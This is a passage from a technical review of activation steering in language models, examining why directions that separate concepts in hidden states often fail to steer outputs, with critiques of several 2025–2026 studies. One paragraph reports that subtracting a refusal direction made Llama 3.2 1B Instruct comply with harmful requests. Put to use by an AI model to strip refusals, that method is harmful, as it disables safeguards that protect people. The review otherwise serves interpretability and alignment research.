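Vector length can't fully explain the correlation. In a separate analysis of the persona datasets, SNR had a higher Pearson correlation with steerability than squared length alone in five of the six models. Length is also less likely to explain Braun's result for the share of questions that move the wrong way, because lengthening a vector makes its effects larger but, for small pushes, doesn't change whether a particular answer gains or loses. Measuring steerability again with vectors of equal length would show how much of the correlation remains.

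Other predictors of steering use different geometric measures. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) finds that sparse autoencoder features tend to be harder to steer when their directions lie close to another feature's, with a rank correlation of −0.49 in a 9-billion-parameter model. A measure from Billa applies the unembedding matrix to inner hidden states, which brings it closer to the output condition. It correlated with steering at 0.86 to 0.91 in five models.

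### A study of 50 behaviours that found no relation

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, reached the opposite conclusion. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception, writing in capital letters, talking like a pirate and impersonating Marie Curie. For each behaviour, they contrasted five prompts that encouraged it with five that discouraged it, using 20 questions with each prompt. GPT-4.1 then scored how strongly the model's free-text responses showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100.

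Across 50 behaviours, the separation between positive and negative examples had a Pearson correlation of −0.045 with the average score after steering (95% confidence interval about −0.32 to 0.24) and a rank correlation of −0.122. Neither was statistically significant. The confidence interval is narrow enough that chance is unlikely to explain the conflict with the other studies.

Bas and Novak are less clear about what they correlated with the scores. They describe the separation as the average difference in activations, but in their list of statistical tests they refer to the difference in trait expression between the positive and negative examples. That would be a difference between two judged scores and wouldn't involve hidden states.

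Their regression favours the second reading, that the separation was a difference in judged scores. A regression slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. With a slope of −0.055 and a correlation of −0.045, the separation must have varied about 0.8 times as much as the scores. Such similar variation would be natural if both were on a scale from 0 to 100, but there is no particular reason to expect it if the separation was a distance between hidden states. If the second reading is right, the result doesn't contradict the other studies, because it isn't about the geometry of hidden states.

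### What could explain the conflict

If Bas and Novak did measure distances between hidden states, their design still differs from the other studies in several ways.

| | Bhattarai and Alhanai | Bas and Novak |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | squared distance relative to spread | raw difference |
| Examples contrasted | two answers to the same question | prompts for and against the behaviour |
| Layers | many | layer 15 |
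| Measure of success | slope of the logit difference | judged score of free text |

Raw distance may predict steerability poorly because it ignores spread. Two classes can be far apart and still overlap if each is wide enough. Bhattarai and Alhanai provide a partial test, because they also correlated the squared distance alone with steerability on the persona datasets. In the Qwen and Gemma models, the Pearson correlations were between 0.60 and 0.72, so raw distance was a fairly good predictor. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was −0.03, which looks similar to the −0.045 that Bas and Novak found with a model of the same family and size.

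The match may be a coincidence. The rank correlation in the same model was 0.49, so larger distances tended to go with higher steerability, and a few extreme values probably obscured this in the Pearson correlation. Those values could come from late layers, where hidden states often have much larger norms. Bas and Novak used a single layer, so late layers can't have obscured a relation in their data, and their rank correlation was slightly negative too. Ignoring spread may explain part of the conflict, but probably not all of it.

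Bas and Novak's measure of success could matter more. They used the score after steering, not the improvement over the unsteered model, so a trait that rises from 80 to 90 counts as a greater success than one that rises from 0 to 60. The starting point doesn't affect a slope in this way. The scores also differed greatly between kinds of behaviour, averaging 90.8 for personality traits but 51.4 for public figures. A vector might separate Marie Curie prompts from others very well without supplying the biographical knowledge needed to impersonate her. Such differences could hide a relation between separation and steering success that exists among similar behaviours.

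Strong steering is another possible cause. Bas and Novak tried coefficients up to 20 and found that trait scores rose at first and then fell. The steered answers had an average relevance of 44, compared with about 80 for prompting, which suggests that many settings were past the useful range. If they didn't scale their vectors to equal length, a larger separation would also mean stronger steering at every coefficient, so scores would start to fall at a lower coefficient. A longer vector raises the slope of a logit difference under weak steering, but it could lower a judged score under strong steering.

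The examples used to build the vectors may also affect how well separation predicts steering. Braun tried seven kinds of training prompt, some of which instructed the model to show or avoid the behaviour. When the prompts included instructions but no answer, ten pairs were enough in most datasets to produce a vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the vector from the full data. The difference vectors from individual pairs agreed closely, presumably because every pair contained the same two instructions. Yet steering was no more reliable than with the other prompts. The main results on d′ and SNR come from pairs that differ in the answer, and they may not apply to pairs that differ in an instruction, which are closer to what Bas and Novak used.

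No study has tested these explanations directly. One experiment could compare most of them by computing d′, SNR and raw distance for all 50 behaviours, from both kinds of example, and steering with vectors of equal length. At several steering strengths, it would measure how much the answer logits and the judged free text changed from the unsteered model. If SNR predicted the change in logits but not in text, the conflict would come mainly from how the studies measure success. If SNR predicted both changes and raw distance predicted neither, the spread within each class would be the likelier explanation.

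## Why a separable concept may not be steerable

A classifier can perfectly detect a concept in a model's hidden states even when adding the classifier's direction to those states does not change the model's output. This can happen because separability is a property of the hidden states at one layer, while the effect of steering depends on the layers after it.

### Many directions separate, few have an effect

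Suppose an engineer adds a small vector v at an inner layer. The last hidden state changes by Jv, where J is again the matrix of derivatives between that layer and the last. Let u_i and u_j be the answer vectors of an aligned and a misaligned token. The aligned logit gains on the misaligned one by

⟨Jv, u_i − u_j⟩ = ⟨v, g⟩, where g = Jᵀ(u_i − u_j)

So g is the inner-layer direction that changes this difference in logits, and steering helps with this pair only if v points partly along g. Whether v separates the hidden states of harmful and harmless texts does not depend on J or the answer vectors.

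Suppose two of the numbers in the hidden state are +1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones. Either number separates the requests perfectly. If the later layers use only the first, adding to the second has no effect on the model's answer. A probe that relied on the second number would detect every harmful request but would be useless for steering.

The difference of means is (2, 2) here, so it includes the number that matters. In general, its inner product with g is the average of ⟨h, g⟩ over the positive texts minus the average over the negative ones. If the quantity that later layers respond to is higher on average in positive texts, adding the difference of means raises it. (This assumes that g is the same for every text, which is at best roughly true.)

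Probes have no such guarantee, because a good probe also cancels noise. Suppose the hidden state is (c + n, n), where c is +1 or −1 depending on the concept and n is unrelated noise. The best probe is (1, −1), which removes the noise and leaves c. The difference of means is (2, 0). If g is (1, 2), adding the difference of means improves the logit difference by 2, but adding the probe's direction worsens it by 1.

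### The best detector is rarely the best steering vector

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions between these two extremes:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference of means, Σ is the covariance of the hidden states within the classes, and I is the identity matrix. (This λ is unrelated to the one in Theorem 1.) When λ is small, w cancels noise, as a good probe does. As λ grows, w approaches the difference of means. They compared the directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount, so no direction could perform better just by disturbing the model more.

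They tested truthfulness and sentiment at ten layers in each of three models. In 59 of the 60 cases, the direction that worked best for steering was closer to the difference of means than the one that worked best for probing, though their criterion, as worded, also counts ties. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference of means itself, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the probing and steering texts matched.

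*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) gives a more extreme example from Llama 3.1 70B, comparing vectors of equal length for suppressing the model's use of tools on maths problems. A linear probe separated the two kinds of hidden state perfectly, yet average tool use was 1.235 when steering with the probe's direction and 0.235 with the difference of means.

Trained probes can still steer well, but how well a direction separates the data does not indicate which vector to add. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examines which of two conflicting instructions Llama 3.1 8B Instruct follows, such as writing in JSON or in plain text. The direction with the strongest linear separation was a difference of means adjusted for covariance, like w when λ is small. Adding it gave a steering score of only 0.156, along with refusals and repetition. The average of four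 probes, each trained on one conflict, scored above 0.65 in six of eight conditions.

A concept can also be equally separable in several models but easier to steer in some than in others. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (Cadile, 2025) reports that empathic text was detected almost perfectly in three models. Steering succeeded 62% of the time in Phi-3 Mini, 65% in Qwen 2.5 7B and 94% in an uncensored Llama model. The Llama figure covers only steering towards empathy, because steering away from it produced empty or garbled text. These are rough estimates, based on 15 test pairs for detection and five responses per steering condition.

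### Reading inner layers through the unembedding matrix

Billa found that probes were over 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, but steering the early layers did nothing. Billa steered with the difference of means throughout, so the result shows that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to which layer to steer, not which direction to use. For sequences such as the days of the week, steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer. For arithmetic, however, the layer chosen by probe accuracy gave an increase of 0.113, compared with 0.130 at the best layer.

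The probe's 93% accuracy may also be weak evidence of separability, because unequal class sizes could produce it. Billa attributes it to the large number of dimensions, but the probe was accurate on held-out prompts, which extra dimensions alone don't explain. The steering set-up suggests that the probe had to distinguish prompts whose answer was the steering target from all the others. If so, 10 of the sequence prompts were in one class and 423 in the other, and a classifier that always chose the larger class would be 98% accurate.

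Billa's alternative, A_lin, needs no training. It uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final rescaling and unembedding matrix directly to an inner hidden state, skipping the remaining layers. A_lin is the share of prompts for which the correct next token has the highest logit of any token under this lens. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, A_lin was zero up to layer 15 for all five kinds of completion and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24.

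Billa also trained a small neural network at each layer to adjust the hidden state before it reaches the unembedding matrix. At layer 18, this network recovered the answers to 88% of arithmetic prompts, while A_lin was still zero. Comparing the two measures gives three regimes.

| Small network recovers the answer | A_lin | Billa's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely | low | no steering method works |
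| Often | low | difference of means fails, but nonlinear methods may work |
| Often | high | difference of means works |

Billa describes the middle regime as nonlinear encoding. A safer description is that the answer isn't yet in the form that the unembedding matrix decodes. The later layers convert it, and could in principle convert an added vector too. They didn't do so in these experiments, but many successful steering vectors for refusal and other behaviours act at middle layers.

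A_lin requires a single correct token, so Billa tested refusal in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct by measuring how well the refusal direction separated 40 harmful prompts from 40 benign ones. Across layers, this separation correlated with the effect of steering at 0.945. At layer 0 the separation was 65% and steering changed nothing. At layer 13 it was 100%, and subtracting the direction made the model comply with harmful requests. For the behaviour most relevant to alignment, plain separability was a good guide to which layer to steer, although Billa steered at only eight layers.

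Billa compared concepts using families of prompts with two possible answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia", and matched their number and wording. Across 24 families (23 in some models), each family's highest A_lin at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its largest steering effect, depending on the model.

Part of this correlation is a floor effect. In Gemma 2 2B, half of the families had an A_lin below 0.1, and steering raised the target's probability by at most 0.024 in those families. Among the families above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 2.8B, but 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three models. The highest of these correlations was in Qwen 1.5B, the smallest of the five models, although Billa associates stronger correlations with larger models. A_lin is good for ruling out concepts that won't steer, but in some models it is much less useful for ranking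 the rest.

A_lin, the measure used to choose where to steer, also doesn't account for later layers. When the final layer, which behaves oddly, was excluded, A_lin identified the best layer or one almost as good for all five kinds of completion. But always steering at the second-to-last layer achieved at least 79% of the best effect, so A_lin was only modestly better than a fixed rule.

Parity is one of two exceptions Billa discusses. It had a moderate A_lin of 0.27, but steering hardly worked because the difference of means did not favour the token "odd". The vector was also short, with a length of 13.9 compared with 112.5 for continents, and Billa added the raw difference, so the push was much weaker for parity.

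The other exception is gender, with an A_lin of 0.50. In the main text, Billa reports that steering raised the probability of "she" by only 0.012 and attributes this to the probability already being about 0.4. That explanation is unconvincing, because p(1 − p) is 0.24 at that level, close to its maximum of 0.25, so a small push should have nearly its greatest effect. The appendix, however, gives an increase of 0.151, the third largest of all the families, which would mean that gender isn't an exception.

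### Invented entities and the 83-degree angle

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B questions about invented entities, such as what the capital of "Norlandia" is. A linear probe perfectly separated invented entities from real ones from layer 5 onwards, but the model still made up an answer about 70% of the time.

Adding the difference of means between the two groups made matters worse by reducing refusals, which fits the earlier calculation. Although the classes were perfectly separable, the difference of means pointed slightly away from refusal, because at layer 25 the hidden states for invented entities had, on average, a smaller component along the refusal direction than those for real entities.

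The 83° angle comes from two other vectors, which Galeone and colleagues built directly from rows of the unembedding matrix.

| Direction | Average of the rows for | Minus the average of the rows for |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | I, Unfortunately, There, It, This | The, In, Paris, Tokyo, 1 |
| Refusal | No, cannot, doesn't, I | The, Yes, is, It |

The detection direction also separated invented from real entities almost perfectly, but its cosine with the refusal direction was only 0.12, an angle of 83°. Across four models the cosine ranged from 0.12 to 0.20, and instruction tuning hardly changed it. Galeone and colleagues see this consistency as evidence that pretraining makes detection and action largely independent.

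But the word lists could produce much of it. "I" is on the positive side of both directions and "The" is on the negative side of both, which brings the directions closer. "It" is on opposite sides, which moves them apart. If all the rows had the same length and were otherwise unrelated, these overlaps alone would give a cosine of 0.11, so using the same lists in every model would give similar angles regardless of how the models represented invented entities.

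Output format, by contrast, seems to be both separable and steerable. When asked for JSON, the model always wrapped it in a markdown code block. Galeone and colleagues subtracted the answer vector of the code-block marker from that of an opening brace. The resulting vector separated wrapped from unwrapped outputs. Adding it at layers 20 to 25 removed the wrapping every time, which none of 100 random directions did.

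Detection and control coincide here only because the same vector is used for both. A detector computed from hidden states was nearly at right angles to that vector. It is also unsurprising that steering worked, since the vector was built from the two answer vectors it had to separate.

For invented entities, Galeone and colleagues tried rotating the detection direction 15° towards refusal:

rotated vector = cos 15° × detection + sin 15° × (part of refusal at right angles to detection)

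They then tested this vector on new questions.

| Questions | No steering | Rotated vector |
|---|---|---|
| 30 obviously invented entities | 40% refused | 73% refused |
| 30 plausible inventions | 13% refused | 60% refused |
| 55 real entities | none wrongly refused | one wrongly refused |

The steering clearly worked, but the test had no condition with the unrotated vector, so it can't show that the rotation helped. In a preliminary trial on 20 invented entities, the refusal rate was between 80% and 90% at every angle from 0° to 90°. It was 85% with the unrotated vector and 90% with the 15° rotation, a difference of one question. In another test, the unrotated vector alone reduced made-up answers from about 70% to 40% without causing any refusals on 50 real questions. So a direction 83° from refusal can still have a substantial effect.

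Galeone and colleagues themselves reject the angle between the detector and the steering vector as a predictor of steering. When they computed the two independently, the cosine was near chance level for output format too, even though format was easy to steer. Their two detectors for invented entities had a cosine of only 0.11 with each other, so there is also no single detection direction to measure. Llama 3.2 1B had a similarly low cosine of 0.20 between detection and refusal, yet it refused prompts about invented entities without steering.

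One suggested check is whether the steering direction also works as a detector. It worked almost perfectly for format but much less well for invented entities, with an AUC of about 0.7. (AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) The idea is reasonable, but two behaviours are too few to test it.

Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, give another reason to doubt that the angle between two directions predicts how differently they steer. They steered answers about climate policy towards values such as social justice. Their probe directions were nearly at right angles to their difference-of-means directions, with cosines of 0.01 to 0.09, and they call the probe directions "causally inert". Yet in their results for a smaller model, the net effect on the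 intended value, after subtracting the effect on other values, was 5.8 percentage points with probes and 5.9 with uncorrected differences of means.

### What the later layers respond to

Capacity, responsiveness and alignment, the three factors in Shafran and Geva's covariance identity, help explain these mixed results. Shafran and Geva measured all three for 50 concepts in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B.

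Capacity is high for only a few directions. The effective number of influential directions was estimated for each context from how strongly the next-token probabilities respond to a small push in every direction. This number equals k if k directions matter equally and the rest don't matter. Its median was between 23 and 47, depending on the model, or about 1% of the dimensions. Difference-of-means directions had 26% more capacity than linear probe directions, which had 38% more than random directions.

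Responsiveness limits which tokens steering can promote. As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering moved went to tokens already in the model's top 2.5%. Steering in random directions gave the same pattern, so this limit comes mostly from the context.

Alignment also varies with context. Shafran and Geva calculated the direction that would best promote a given concept in each of several texts. For most models, the directions for the same concept in different texts had an average cosine similarity below 0.2. A direction taken from one text kept at most 40% of its alignment in another, and less than 10% in early layers.

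They illustrate this with a prompt in which box A is blue and box B is green, and the model has to complete the colour of box A. They added a vector for "green" at different positions. Its predicted effect on the answer was 3.2 times as large at the word "green" as at the last position. The output was more sensitive to changes at the last position, but alignment there was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green".

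The main experiment added differences of means while the models processed 16,000 passages of web text. For each factor, it compared the top quarter of cases (high) with the bottom quarter (low). Steering promoted the concept 84% less when only capacity was low, and 95% less when only responsiveness was low, than when all three factors were high. When alignment was low, steering could suppress the concept it was supposed to promote.

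For small pushes, the first two results follow from the identity, since the effect is the product of the three factors. The experiment mainly shows that the identity remains useful for pushes of realistic size. The percentages also depend on how much each factor varies in ordinary text. Most concepts are very unlikely in most passages, so we should expect a large drop when responsiveness is low, and this doesn't mean that responsiveness is the most important factor.

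The reversal is more informative about Theorem 1. The margin condition requires every concept token to gain more than every other token, which would make alignment positive. The condition therefore fails in any passage where a small push suppresses the concept. However, some of these failures may come from the labels. Shafran and Geva counted a token as expressing the concept if it appeared in text written to show the concept but never in a few hundred neutral sentences, so many incidental words would qualify.

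They then used capacity to improve probes. For each concept and layer, they found the 128 directions with the highest average capacity and trained a probe restricted to them. Its median accuracy was 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for an ordinary probe. The median steering score, which combines expression of the concept with fluency, rose by 17% in Llama, 23% in Mistral, 57% in Qwen and 118% in Gemma. But the restricted probes often did no better than a plain difference of means.

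Shafran and Geva say the improvement occurs because ordinary probes rely partly on directions with little effect on the output. This can't fully explain it, because if the excluded part of a probe did nothing, a larger coefficient would make up for it, and they had chosen the best of 14 coefficients for each method. Either the excluded part does some harm under strong steering, or training within the 128 directions finds a better vector.

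### Detecting errors without correcting them

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tried to correct wrong answers to trivia questions in seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They contrasted the hidden states for correct and incorrect answers to get a vector, which they added at one layer, just before the answer began. None of the six steering strengths corrected any answers in any model.

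This is a weak example of a separable concept that can't be steered, because the concept was not very separable. The probes had AUCs of 0.58 to 0.73, and in most of the models, the probability that the model assigned to its own answer was a better detector than the probe.

The task was also unusually hard for a steering vector. A hidden state may indicate that an answer is likely to be wrong without containing the right one. Since different questions need different tokens, the later layers would have to turn the same vector into a different shift for each question, using knowledge the model may not have.

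Still, zero corrections among more than 2,000 wrong answers is surprising. Roy and colleagues also found no corrections when they sampled answers instead of always taking the most probable token, although resampling alone should occasionally produce a right answer. They do not report using the same steering code successfully on another behaviour, so a fault in the steering or scoring remains possible.

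Steering a model to admit uncertainty is easier because the same words suit every question. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "unknown" on questions about obscure facts. Abstentions rose by 18 to 44 percentage points when the model's wrong answers varied from sample to sample, but by only 2 to 5 points when it kept giving the same wrong answer. Steering rarely produced the correct answer, even when the model had given it in another sample.

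### From separable hidden states to the margin condition

These failures are all consistent with Theorem 1, because its condition concerns the shift at the output. A steering failure usually corresponds to a particular term in the theorem.

| Problem | Term in Theorem 1 |
|---|---|
| The later layers mostly ignore the vector | λ is close to zero |
| The shift raises all the likely answers equally | Δ is close to zero |
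| The shift favours misaligned answers | there is no positive margin |
| The aligned answers are almost impossible | B₀ is close to −1 |

In the last case, the margin condition can hold while the behaviour barely changes, because B is on the flat end of its S-curve.

The failures undercut Wolf and colleagues' inference that if hidden states are separable, a shift will separate the answers. Separability at an inner layer does not limit λ, Δ or B₀, and in Galeone and colleagues' experiment, even a difference of means that separated the two classes perfectly pushed the model the wrong way.

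Separability is still a reasonable basis for choosing which vectors to try. Several of the clearest failures involve the directions of trained probes, whereas Wolf and colleagues used principal components of paired differences. Among differences of means, a high signal-to-noise ratio goes with better steering, although Bhattarai and Alhanai caution that the separation may have no "direct computational relevance" to the model.

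An engineer has to take the later layers into account to find out whether a vector is likely to meet the condition. One backward pass through them gives g for a chosen pair of answers, and the sign of ⟨v, g⟩ shows whether a small push along v would favour the aligned answer. The engineer would have to repeat this for other pairs and queries, and measure the logits directly for larger pushes.
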